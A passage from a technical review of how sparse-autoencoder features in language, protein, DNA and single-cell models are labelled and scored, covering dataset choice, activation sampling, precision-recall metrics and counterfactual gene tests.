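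Another method has the same problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained classifiers to find the direction in the network's internal state that best separates images with a given concept from those without it. For 32 concepts, the average cosine between the direction from ADE20k and the one from Pascal was below 0.1, so the two were almost perpendicular. Yet the classifiers were accurate on both datasets. A direction can therefore detect a concept well in one dataset without being the direction that represents it in every dataset.

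The choice of dataset can also determine which SAE features get a label at all. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) studied SAEs with about 131,000 features per layer for the language model Gemma 2 9B. In a sample of 10 million tokens from one collection of web text, 15% of the features in an average layer never fired. With text closer to the SAEs' training data, the figure was 1%. About 18,000 features per layer would therefore have looked dead only because of the choice of text. Lengthening each passage from 256 to 1,024 tokens reduced the share that never fired in the first collection from 15% to 5%.

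Labels from the two collections scored almost equally, with medians of 0.74 and 0.76 on a test where guessing gives 0.5. These scores are reassuring about the labels' quality, but they don't show that a feature would receive the same label from both collections. If the researchers tested each label on text from the collection that produced it, both labels for neuron 239 would also score well.

### Features labelled on one cell line

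These experiments used text and images, but the same reasoning applies to Kendiukhov's gene lists for Geneformer, which all come from K562 cells. A single cell line is a much narrower sample of cells than Quora is of English. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. K562 is a poor choice by that standard, because Geneformer's training data included no cell lines.

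A feature may be only weakly active in a narrow probe dataset, and a ranked gene list doesn't show this. Suppose a feature reaches an activation of 10 in B cells but never exceeds 1 in K562 cells. Ranking the K562 genes still gives a list of 20, which looks no different from the list for a feature that reaches 10 in K562 cells. A label based on this list would describe only the feature's weak activations. Publishing the feature's maximum for each cell type beside the label would reveal the problem.

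A researcher could also rank the genes separately in several cell types and compare the lists. The comparison should include only genes that all the cell types express. If a feature's top genes in K562 cells, immune cells and kidney cells all belong to the same pathway, the label probably applies beyond K562. If the lists differ, the label should name the cells, as in "signalling genes in K562".

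Using new cells to relabel features cannot fully make up for an SAE having learned those features from K562 cells. If a direction for B cells did not help reconstruct K562 cells, the SAE may not have learned one. It will still produce active features for a B cell, because the TopK step keeps the 32 largest values at every position, however poorly they fit. Before relabelling features, a researcher should therefore check how much of the variance in the new cells the SAE can reconstruct. If that share is much lower than in K562 cells, the features describe the new cells badly.

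### Choosing examples from the whole range

To avoid relying too much on the top activations, researchers usually sample examples from the whole activation range. They commonly divide the range either into bins that each hold the same number of activations, such as deciles, or into intervals of equal width. The two methods give very different samples when most activations are small.

Suppose a feature has 1,000 non-zero activations between 0 and 10, and a researcher wants ten examples. The researcher could draw two from each of five equal-width intervals, or two from each of five bins that hold 200 activations each.

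| Activation | Positions | Examples with equal-width intervals | Average number with equal-count bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 800 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 to 4 | 140 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 4 to 6 | 40 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 6 to 8 | 15 | 2 | 0.15 |
| 8 to 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.05 |

Four of the five equal-count bins lie entirely below 2. A sample of ten examples from these five bins represents typical activations accurately but usually contains none above 6. With equal-width bins, four of the ten examples come from above 6, where only 2% of the activations lie.

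Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, compared equal-count and equal-width spacing on an image-recognition network. They found the main directions of variation in a layer's activations and generated images for 32 points along each direction. Equal-count spacing put too many of the points near zero, because most activations were there. Equal-width spacing gave the most informative series of images. This evidence is limited, since they judged the images by eye and the directions were not SAE features. Their goal also favored equal-width spacing, because they wanted to see how the response changed from one end of a direction to the other.

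Equal-count bins suit a label meant to describe a feature's typical activity, which is the argument for the deciles that one critic of Templeton and colleagues preferred. Equal-width intervals are more useful for checking whether the feature's meaning changes with activation strength.

Strong activations also arguably deserve more weight than their share of the count, because the SAE's training loss is a squared distance. If every activation in the table is at the middle of its interval, the 2% above 6 account for 27% of the sum of squares. Weak activations may also be interference between overlapping directions and have no separate meaning. A label that ignores them then doesn't fully describe when the feature fires, but it may describe well what the feature contributes.

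Some current work draws its active examples from the upper half of the activation range. Kurochkin and colleagues give a language model 16 examples with activations above the median and ask it for a label. They then test the label on up to 64 other examples from the upper half and an equal number of inactive ones. This is a much broader sample than the top 16, but a label could be wrong for every activation below the median and still get a perfect score. Another compromise is to combine the top examples with a few from each quarter of the range, so that the strongest pattern is visible and weaker examples can show where it fails.

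A researcher with a gene list can also rank the genes at which a feature is active by activation strength, divide them into equal-sized bands, and run the enrichment test on each band. If gene sets for cell division are enriched only in the top band, the label applies only to the genes where the feature is most active. If they are enriched in every band, the choice of 20 genes had little effect on the label.

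### Labels from top, random and decile samples

In 2024, Paulo and colleagues ran the first large comparison of these sampling methods, on more than 500 features. A language model wrote a label for each feature from 40 short passages. The passages came from the top of the ranking, from a random sample of all active passages, or in equal numbers from the ten deciles. A second model then used the label to predict which of 200 passages activated the feature. Half of these passages did not activate it, and the other half contained ten from each decile.

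Labels from the top examples had lower average accuracy than those from the other two samples. They produced fewer false positives but missed more active passages, especially in the lower deciles. Accuracy for the other labels also fell towards the lower deciles, but less steeply. The random and decile samples gave very similar results, as expected, since a random sample of 40 contains four passages from each decile on average.

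Two features show what can go wrong in each direction. The table gives the share of passages that the second model classified correctly.

| Feature | Label from top examples | Accuracy | Label from the whole range | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Buff" | The concept of a buffer that separates or protects | 0.74 | Buffers and zones, but also "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 0.93 |
| Food | Food and eating, often leftovers | 0.89 | Words near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity | 0.54 |

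The top examples for the "buff" feature all concerned one meaning, but the weaker ones revealed that the feature responds to a string of letters. For the food feature, a pattern that was clear in the top examples was hard to see in the weaker ones, so the resulting label was little better than a guess. Paulo and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common each kind of error is.

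The test also favours labels based on the whole range of activations, because it gives every decile equal weight. The weakest tenth of a feature's activations therefore counts as much as the strongest. Paulo and colleagues point out that labels based on top examples would lose their disadvantage if the test used only strong activations. This is a fair criticism of earlier tests, which used only strong activations. But a researcher who needs to know what a very high activation means would reasonably choose the narrower label that comes from top examples.

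### Accuracy by activation level without a label

When accuracy falls at weaker activations, the cause may be a poor label, or the activations themselves may be harder to understand. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, separated these two causes by leaving out the label. They showed a person or a language model five passages with words marked in each. Four came from the same decile of a feature's activations, so they activated it at about the same strength, and the fifth did not activate it. The person or model had to pick out the fifth, and guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

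The human participants were Paulo and Belrose themselves. They were right 65% of the time over 56 features, and 78% of the time on the highest deciles. Accuracy on the lowest decile was lower but still well above 20%. For the features easiest to interpret overall, accuracy stayed above 75% even in that decile. Weak activations are therefore harder to interpret, with or without a label, but they are far from pure noise. The features came from SAEs for a small language model with 135 million parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models or to cells.

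A second version of the test checked whether a feature's meaning changes with activation strength. All five passages now activated the feature, but one came from a different activation decile from the other four. If strong and weak activations meant the same thing, it would be impossible to tell which passage was the odd one out.

| Four passages from | One passage from | Accuracy of a language model |
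|---|---|---|
| The highest decile | The lowest decile | 51% |
| Low deciles | A high decile | About 13% |
| Neighbouring deciles | Neighbouring deciles | Close to 20% |

The 51% rules out the idea that most features switch on for a single concept and mean the same thing at every strength. But the model was less accurate than when the odd passage was inactive, so weak examples still resemble strong ones more than inactive passages do. Paulo and Belrose expected that a feature measuring the degree of something would give similar accuracy whether the odd example was weak or strong, but the accuracies differed. One possible reason is that four strong examples establish a clear pattern, which makes a weak one stand out, while four weak examples establish no pattern. A strong example among them may then look like the most typical of the five, which would explain why the model did worse than guessing.

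### The Redbubble feature

A small experiment posted on an online forum in May 2026 suggested that a label based on a feature's top examples can fail to describe examples ranked only a few places lower. The experiment used 40 random features from an SAE with about 262,000 features, trained on a late layer of the language model Gemma 3 27B. A language model labelled each feature from its top five examples. Another model then used the label to try to distinguish the examples ranked 6 to 15 from examples that activated other features.

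The average score was close to chance. Two other methods replaced the passages with written descriptions of the model's internal state at those passages, and they did no better. In a separate test that compared the wording of labels and passages, about 40% of the labels were closer to the inactive passages than to the active ones.

Feature 62551 is the clearest case. Its label, based on the top five examples, refers to parts of the word "Redbubble" and common function words in instructions about Redbubble, a website that prints customers' designs on products. The top three examples are about making money on Redbubble. The label doesn't fit the fourth, even though it was one of the five used to produce it. That example resembles a page of questions and answers from a shop that sells honey. The seventh is a note about a software fix, and the eighth is an encyclopaedia-style article about an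 Indian bandit. One of the alternative methods gave a label about online selling in general, which covers the honey shop but not the software fix or the bandit.

The author suggests that the scores are low either because the labels describe only the very top of the ranking or because the scoring methods are faulty. Forty features from one layer of one model is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain the average. If the scoring model guessed independently on 20 passages for each feature, the average would typically land within about 0.02 of 0.5, so a method that worked even moderately well should have averaged clearly above that range.

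The results of Paulo and colleagues make a fault in the scoring more plausible. Their labels from top examples worked best on strong activations and failed mainly on weak ones. Ranks 6 to 15 are still strong activations for any feature that fires thousands of times, so labels from the top five should have done fairly well there. Running the same scoring on features whose meaning is beyond doubt, such as one that fires only on a particular word, would help check this. If accurate labels for those features also scored near chance, the scoring would be at fault, and the 40 labels would remain untested.

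## Testing whether a label fits

Some methods for scoring labels give a perfect score to a label that is far too broad, and others give one to a label that is far too narrow.

### Precision, recall and the scores that combine them

The simplest scores come from counting inputs. Let $F$ be the number of inputs on which a feature is active, $L$ the number that fit the label, and $B$ the number that meet both conditions.

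| Score | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | $B/F$ | Share of the active inputs that fit the label |
| Recall | $B/L$ | Share of the inputs fitting the label on which the feature is active |
| F1 | $2B/(F+L)$ | The harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | $B/(F+L-B)$ | Inputs in both groups, divided by inputs in at least one |

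Oikarinen and colleagues swap the first two names because they treat the label as a prediction of the feature's activity. Their results appear below under the names in this table.

F1 equals $2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$, so the two scores rank labels in the same order. Network Dissection's overlap score is an IoU, and its threshold of 0.04 corresponds to an F1 of about 0.08.

All four scores need a cutoff for "active". The area under the precision-recall curve avoids this choice. A researcher ranks the inputs by activation, moves down the ranking, and calculates the precision $P_i$ and recall $R_i$ of the first $i$ inputs. The area is

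$$\sum_i (R_i-R_{i-1})\,P_i.$$

Suppose three of six inputs fit the label, and they rank first, second and fourth. Recall rises by a third at each of these ranks, where precision is 1, 1 and 3/4, so the area under the precision-recall curve is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3, or about 0.92.

Oikarinen and colleagues call this the inverse version. Their standard version ranks the inputs by how well they fit the label and applies a cutoff to the activations. If every input either fits the label or doesn't, the standard version equals $PR+(1-P)f$, where $P$ is precision, $R$ is recall and $f$ is the share of inputs on which the feature is active. For a rarely active feature, this is close to $PR$.

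### Why top examples cannot expose a broad label

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A made-up "pets" neuron activates only on the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

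"Pet" and "animal" both have perfect precision, so only recall distinguishes them. But recall alone can't distinguish "pet" from the narrower labels "dog" and "cat", which also have perfect recall.

A common way to test a label is to show people the feature's top examples and ask whether the label fits them. This measures only precision, so it can't show that a label is too broad. Here, "animal" and "thing in a photograph" would score as well as "pet", and adding more top examples wouldn't change that. The evidence against "animal" is the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which fit the label but don't activate the neuron. A ranking by activation therefore puts them at the bottom.

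### The same scores for gene labels

Suppose a feature is active at 50 genes, and three gene sets overlap with them. The numbers are made up.

| Label | Genes in the set | Active genes in the set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell cycle | 600 | 45 | **0.90** | 0.075 | 0.14 |
| G2/M phase | 100 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | **0.53** |
| Kinetochore | 10 | 10 | 0.20 | **1** | 0.33 |

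"Cell cycle" has the highest precision, although the feature is inactive at 555 of that set's 600 genes. "Kinetochore" has the highest recall but leaves out 40 of the 50 active genes. "G2/M phase" has the highest F1, because its precision is only a little lower than that of "cell cycle" and its recall is much higher.

An enrichment test can give a low p-value to a label that fits poorly. In the earlier example, an overlap of four between a feature's 20 top genes and a 200-gene pathway has a p-value of 0.00004, but its precision is 0.2, its recall is 0.02 and its F1 is 0.04. The feature would count as annotated even though the label describes only a fifth of its top genes. Reporting F1 beside the p-value would show the poor fit.

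A fixed list of 20 genes also limits the F1 of a correct label. Even if all 20 genes belong to the 600-gene set, F1 cannot exceed $40/620$, or 0.06. For the 100-gene set, the limit is 0.33. A researcher should therefore calculate recall from all the genes at which the feature is active, which requires a rule for what counts as active, such as a minimum firing frequency.

The gene set also needs trimming to the genes that the cells express, because the others cannot activate the feature. If the cells express only 300 of the 600 cell-cycle genes, including the 45, the recall of "cell cycle" is 45/300, or 0.15.

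### Two tests for the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 scores by deliberately damaging correct labels. Both tests start with a unit and its correct concept, which is already marked on every input that fits it.

- The missing-labels test removes the marks from a random half of those inputs, which imitates a label that is too narrow.
- The extra-labels test adds marks to random other inputs until there are twice as many, which imitates a label that is too broad.

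A sound score should fall in both cases. If a unit matched its concept perfectly, the first change lowers its precision to 0.5 and the second lowers its recall to 0.5. Either change lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67 and IoU from 1 to 0.5.

To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units, both among real units from image and language models and among simulated ones. For some of the scores, the table gives the share of real units for which the score fell.

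| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 and IoU | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Correlation (Pearson) | 99% | 100% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Pass |
| Area under the precision-recall curve (standard) | 96% | 99% | Pass |
| Precision alone | 99% | 0% | Fail |
| Recall alone | 46% | 100% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fail |
| Correlation on top and random examples | 88% | 60% | Fail |

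Five of the 18 scores passed, counting F1 and IoU separately, and two gave mixed results. One of those two, inverse area, fell short only on simulated units with perfectly balanced data. That doesn't prevent its use on sparse features, which are inactive on nearly every input.

Most of the failures come from rarity. A feature active at 0.69% of positions is inactive at the other 99.31%, so a label that fits nothing has an accuracy of 99.31%. On concepts that covered more than 10% of the inputs, every score except precision could detect the extra labels.

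Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories instead of random marks, which are an artificial kind of error, and got nearly the same results. They present the tests as a minimum requirement. A score can pass both and still be a poor guide to which label is best.

A separate check used units whose function was known, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. It measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation reached 0.88, F1 0.81, recall alone 0.80 and precision alone only 0.67. One likely reason recall did so well here, despite failing the missing-labels test, is that most of the incorrect labels belonged to unrelated concepts, which are easier to reject than a label that is slightly too narrow.

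Unlike F1, correlation uses the size of each activation, so a label scores higher if it fits where the feature is strong. A researcher who cares equally about weak and strong activations might prefer F1 with a low cutoff.

### Mixing top examples with random ones

Correlation passes both tests on a random sample of inputs but fails when half the sample comes from the top of the ranking. Researchers often include top-ranked inputs because a random sample may contain no active ones. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones.

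Suppose a feature is active on 0.2% of inputs, and a label fits all of those and also 2% of the rest. The feature is then active on only 9% of the inputs the label fits, so recall is 9%. Each random input has about a 2% chance of exposing the error, so the chance that none of the 25 does is $0.98^{25}$, or 60%. In most samples, a label eleven times too broad gets the same score as a perfect one. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that this bias explains why earlier labels for a language model's neurons had very high correlations on mixed samples but fairly low F1 scores in a later study.

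A sample with equal numbers of active and inactive inputs causes a related problem. Suppose a language model uses a label to predict which passages activate a feature, and it marks 80% of the active passages and 5% of the inactive ones. In a balanced sample, 94% of the marked passages are active. If the feature is active on 0.69% of passages in ordinary text, only 10% of the marked passages there are active. The balanced figure is higher because the sample leaves out most of the inactive passages that the model would wrongly mark.

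Balanced samples are still useful for comparing labels for the same feature. To estimate recall in ordinary data, a researcher can weight each sampled input by the number of inputs it represents. The sample then needs many more than 25 inactive inputs, because with only 25, a single error counts as an error on a large part of the data.

### Features that miss inputs like their own examples

Low recall can also result from the feature itself. A feature may be active on some requests for medical advice but inactive on other, very similar ones, so even a carefully written label would cover texts that don't activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this happens in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They defined a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to its activating examples.

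The test of each feature started with 15 short passages that activated it, ten from the top of the ranking and five sampled in proportion to activation. GPT-4.1-mini, a language model from OpenAI, then wrote ten texts similar to these passages. The feature's sensitivity score was the share of the new texts that activated it.

Tian and colleagues left the written label out of the prompt. If they had generated the new texts from a label and the feature had not activated, either the label could have been wrong or the feature unreliable. In early trials, adding automatically written labels to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They attribute this to labels that were too general, which is the error that top examples cannot reveal.

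The main experiment sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Tian and colleagues kept features that had at least 15 examples in two million tokens and that stayed active on at least 90% of their own examples after shortening. That left 2,061 features. Most scored well, but high interpretability did not guarantee high sensitivity:

| Features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9 | Number | Share |
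|---|---|---|
| All | 1,347 | 100% |
| Active on at most half of the new texts | 82 | 6.1% |
| Active on at most a fifth of the new texts | 23 | 1.7% |

With ten texts per feature, some of the 82 features may have scored low by chance. A feature that is active on 80% of such texts in the long run would score 50% or less about 3% of the time. It would score 20% or less only about once in 13,000 tests, so chance cannot explain the 23.

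The new texts could also have failed to activate features because they were poor imitations of the real examples. To check, human annotators, including at least one author, compared texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 new texts that had failed to activate a feature, they rated 79% as indistinguishable from its examples and one as unrelated. They rated 83% of real activating passages as indistinguishable. The failures therefore seem to come from the features rather than from poor imitation.

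Tian and colleagues describe this 6% as many features, though it is a small minority. The figure may be too low for the SAE as a whole, because the filters had removed nearly 80% of the sample, including rare features and those that depend on longer passages.

Average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs, falling from 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. A similar decline appeared in seven SAE designs. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one. A "math" feature may be inactive on algebra because an "algebra" feature is active there, and using one feature instead of two makes the code sparser. In a gene-expression model, a "cell cycle" feature could be inactive on G2/M genes for the same reason. Its label would fit the genes on its list but wrongly suggest that the feature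 also responds to a large group of genes missing from that list.

For cells, a researcher could use real data instead of the generated texts. They would select new donors' cells that closely resemble those in the feature's top percentile, and count how many activate the feature.

### Scoring protein features against a database

Biological databases are another source of labelled inputs. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) used Swiss-Prot, a reviewed protein database, to score features from ESM-2, a language model that takes a protein's amino acid sequence as input. They trained SAEs with 10,240 features on each of the model's six layers. Swiss-Prot records which amino acids belong to binding sites, domains (sections of a protein that fold into their own shape) and other structures. They compared the features with 433 such concepts.

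They divided each feature's activations by its maximum over 50,000 proteins and tried five cutoffs: 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. For each feature-concept pair, they kept the cutoff with the highest F1. A label that fits only at 0.8 describes only the feature's strongest activations, so it should be published with its cutoff.

Counting recall by amino acid gave misleading results for long domains. Feature 7653 is active at two positions that rarely change in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. In the test data, it was active at both positions in all 45 of these domains, with perfect precision. But the domains are hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall was 0.011 and its F1 only 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore count precision by amino acid but recall by domain, where a domain counts as found if the feature is active anywhere in it. This raises the feature's recall and F1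 to 1.

The adjusted score measures whether a feature can find a domain, which is useful for annotating proteins, but it no longer measures how much of the domain the feature covers. The label "tyrosine recombinase domain" now gets a perfect score, although "two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases" describes the feature much better. Similarly, if a score counted a whole cell as found when the feature is active at any one of its genes, it would not measure how many of the cell's genes the feature covers.

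With 433 concepts and five cutoffs, each feature had 2,165 chances to get a high F1 by luck. Simon and Zou split the proteins into two halves, chose the pairs of features and concepts on one half, and counted only those with an F1 above 0.5 on both halves.

| Source of the units | Units per layer | Most units matched at any layer | Concepts matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 10,240 | 2,548 | 143 |
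| ESM-2 neurons | 320 | 46 | 15 |

The counts exaggerate the gap because each layer has 32 times as many features as neurons. At the best layer for each, about 25% of features matched a concept, compared with 14% of neurons. A control experiment supports the SAE result. SAEs trained on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights had no features that matched the biological concepts, though hundreds matched single types of amino acid. A label such as "glycine" is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything.

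Across layers, Swiss-Prot concepts labelled fewer than 20% of features. Simon and Zou had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe each of 1,200 random features, then use the description to predict the feature's highest activation in new proteins. The median correlation between predicted and real values was 0.72. They chose the proteins to cover all levels of activation, with only about a quarter inactive, so this figure probably has the same bias as other mixed samples. It shows that the descriptions can separate strong activation from weak, but is less informative about how many inactive proteins in the whole database would also fit the descriptions.

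### When the annotation is incomplete

A database can be wrong about which inputs fit a label. The table shows how random errors of this kind affect the scores of a rarely active feature that matches its label perfectly.

| Error in the database | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half of the fitting inputs are unmarked | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | About 0.5 |
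| Half of the marked inputs don't fit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | About 0.5 |

Missing annotation lowers precision because some correct activations look like mistakes. Recall stays the same because it depends only on the inputs the database marks. These are the same changes as in the missing-labels and extra-labels tests. Any score that can detect a narrow label will therefore also penalise a correct label in an incomplete database, and readers cannot distinguish the two cases from the scores alone.

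Gaps in real databases are seldom random. If a database covers mainly well-studied proteins and a feature works best on those, the feature's measured recall will be too high.

Generated inputs create the same gap artificially. Researchers often mark the generated inputs as fitting the label and everything else in a dataset as not fitting, although some of it does. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend using generated inputs to measure recall and a separate check of real inputs that activate the feature to measure precision.

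A researcher has to look at a label's apparent mistakes to tell whether the label is wrong or an annotation is missing. Simon and Zou found that feature 939 was active at one position in the Nudix box, a short pattern shared by a family of enzymes. Only one of the proteins that strongly activated it had no Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot, but another database, InterPro, lists the pattern for that protein. They similarly used feature 436 to find a missing annotation for a domain called peptidase S1.

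These cases show that some apparent errors are gaps in the database, but Simon and Zou present them as examples, so we can't tell from them how common such gaps are. A fair estimate would come from checking a random sample of a feature's apparent errors against the second database, along with the same number of proteins on which the feature is inactive for comparison.

Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, automated much of this work. Their pipeline has three parts:

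1. It compares each feature with more than 20 sources of annotation, including ones that arrange their categories in a hierarchy.
2. It aligns the three-dimensional structures around the places where the feature is active, to see whether they have the same shape.
3. It asks a language model to describe the feature.

Using many sources reduces the number of missing annotations, and a hierarchy allows a label to be broad or narrow as needed. Having more candidate labels also gives each feature more chances to match one by luck, which makes separate test data more important. The structural comparison needs no annotations, so it can show that a feature responds to one consistent shape even if no database has a name for that shape, though it cannot supply the name.

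The pipeline found at least 491 missing annotations in CATH, a database that classifies domains by their structure. Silberg and colleagues also tested the features on unannotated proteins from environmental samples. In these proteins, 615 of the 10,240 features (6%) were active at consistently similar structures. The other 94% may include features for single amino acids or sequence patterns, which a structural test would miss.

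### Starting with the concept

A researcher can also start with a concept and look for a matching feature, whereas all of these methods start with a feature and look for a label. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues did this in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, using a model trained on DNA. The approach suits DNA because even an expert cannot tell what a feature's top DNA sequences have in common by reading them.

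Their method, contrastive feature search, uses DNA in which biologists have already marked the concept. In its simplest form, it averages each feature's activation inside the marked regions and outside them, and ranks the features by

$$D_j=\bar a_{j,\text{inside}}-\bar a_{j,\text{outside}}.$$

Subtracting the outside average removes features that are active throughout the genome, such as one that responds to bacterial DNA in general. The highest-ranked features are then candidates for the concept.

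Oikarinen and colleagues tested this difference as a score for labels, calling it mean activation difference. It failed the missing-labels test, where the score fell for only 60% of real units. It also has weaknesses when used to rank features. Suppose a concept covers 1% of all positions.

| Feature | Average inside | Average outside | Difference | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at every marked position, 0 elsewhere | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
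| 10 at every marked position and at as many others | 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.67 |
| 30 at half of the marked positions, 0 elsewhere | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0.67 |

The third feature ranks first although it misses half of the concept. The second is wrong half the time it is active but loses only 1% of its score, because its errors are spread over a very large area. The search works well for narrowing thousands of features to a few candidates, which then need a test such as F1. Goodfire, which helped to train the SAE, ran such a test in *Interpreting Evo 2*, using Simon and Zou's F1 with recall counted by domain.

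The search linked feature 19746 to prophages, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. In *E. coli*, the feature is active at annotated prophages. It is also active at CRISPR spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as a record of past infections. When Brixi and colleagues replaced the spacers with scrambled sequences, the feature remained active. They conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses and has not simply memorised viral sequences. Because the feature can also be active where there is no viral DNA, "prophage" alone is too narrow a label.

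Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, tested the feature independently on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it activated cleanly at the prophages, but in others it was noisy or active mostly elsewhere. They smoothed the activations, merged nearby regions, and then scored the feature with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation for yes-or-no data.

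| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Feature 19746 | 0.636 |
| Classifier trained on Evo 2's internal state | 0.680 |
| geNomad, a conventional prophage-detection program | About 0.79 |

A single feature performed almost as well as a classifier trained for the task, so the label describes something the feature really detects. The variation between genomes is a reason to check the label before relying on it in a new species.

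Missing annotations probably lower these scores, but it is uncertain by how much. Brixi and colleagues found feature 19746 active in regions that geNomad did not mark as viral but that contained genes typical of prophages. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 unmarked regions that at least two of the DNA models in their benchmark had flagged. They judged 22 to be likely prophages and 92 possible ones. Most of the others had only weak signs of a virus or were other kinds of mobile DNA, which share many genes with prophages. If feature 19746 behaves like those models, some of its apparent errors may be other mobile DNA rather than unannotated prophages.

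Some concepts allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can create the examples themselves. To find a feature for damaging mutations, Brixi and colleagues introduced mutations into thousands of human coding sequences. Feature 24278, from a separate SAE, responded most to mutations that shift the reading frame or end the protein early. The researchers knew exactly which inputs fitted the label, and the original sequences served as controls.

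Contrastive search would also compare Geneformer's feature 1116 with the other features at layer 0. If dozens of them separated B cells from other immune cells better than feature 1116 did, the "B cell activation" label would belong to one of them.

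## What a label does not show about the model or the cell

A label can score well on new data and still leave open why the feature is active, what the model does with it, and whether real cells work in the way the label suggests. A reader could take "B cell activation" to mean any of four things:

- Ranking: genes involved in B cell activation are among those where the feature is most active.
- Cause: the expression of those genes makes the feature active.
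- Use: the model relies on the feature when it makes predictions about those genes.
- Biology: the genes that the feature groups together affect one another in real cells.

Top-gene lists, enrichment tests and F1 scores describe only the ranking. To test what makes a feature activate, a researcher has to change the genes in the input and measure the feature's activation. Testing whether the model uses the feature requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's output. Claims about biology have to be tested in living cells.

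### Changing genes to see what activates a feature

A gene can top a feature's list without causing the activation. Suppose a feature is active at *CDK1* only in cells that also express *MKI67*, a marker of dividing cells. Removing *MKI67* from the input could then turn off the feature at *CDK1*, but the ranking would count the activation under *CDK1*.

Claye and colleagues looked for causes by changing one gene at a time. They trained SAEs on whole-cell vectors from scGPT and from scVI, a smaller model that summarises each cell in 50 numbers. Their method has four steps:

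1. Take the ten cells in which the feature is most active.
2. Pair each with the three cells that have the most similar vectors among those in which the feature is inactive. These partners are called counterfactuals.
3. Replace one gene's expression in the active cell with its value in the partner, run the model again, and record how far the activation falls.
4. Repeat for every gene, average over the 30 pairs, and discard genes with an average fall below 0.05.

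If $a(\mathbf{x})$ is the feature's activation in the active cell and $\mathbf{x}^{(g)}$ is the same cell with gene $g$'s value taken from the partner, the gene's score for one pair is

$$s_g = a(\mathbf{x}) - a(\mathbf{x}^{(g)}).$$

scGPT takes in 1,200 genes per cell, so scoring one feature can require 36,000 runs of the model. For most features, more than three genes passed the cutoff.

If a gene has the same expression in both cells, the replacement changes nothing and the gene's score is exactly zero. A B-cell marker expressed equally in two B cells therefore scores zero, even if the feature would switch off without it. The score measures what makes the feature active in one cell and inactive in a similar one, which is only part of what the activation depends on.

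Changing one gene at a time also gives odd results when genes work together. In this made-up example, genes P and Q each have an expression of 5 in the active cell and 0 in its partner.

| Activation equals | Original activation | After replacing P alone | Score of P | Score of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average of P and Q | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The larger of P and Q | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The smaller of P and Q | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

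In the middle row, the feature depends entirely on P and Q, but replacing either one alone shows no effect because the other can substitute for it. This could be a common problem, since genes in the same pathway tend to rise and fall together. Replacing genes in pairs or groups would reveal the dependence but would require many more runs.

### How the causal genes compare with differential expression

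Schuster named features by differential expression between cells where the feature is active and cells where it is inactive. Suppose the expression of genes P and Q rises during an infection, but the feature depends only on P. Differential expression will list both genes, but the replacement test will list only P.

Claye and colleagues compared the two lists with deletion curves. They ranked the genes by each method, replaced them one after another from the top, and plotted how much activation remained after each step, up to 100 genes. Activation fell further when they used the ranking from the replacement test. Both methods used counterfactual cells, so a poorly matched comparison group does not explain the difference.

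The comparison somewhat favours the replacement test, because its scores measure the effect of the same kind of change used to produce the curve. The other ranking also used fold change, which can place a gene near the top when its expression rises from almost nothing to very little. A ranking by absolute difference in expression might have done better. The result still shows that the genes with the largest fold changes are often not the ones a feature depends on most.

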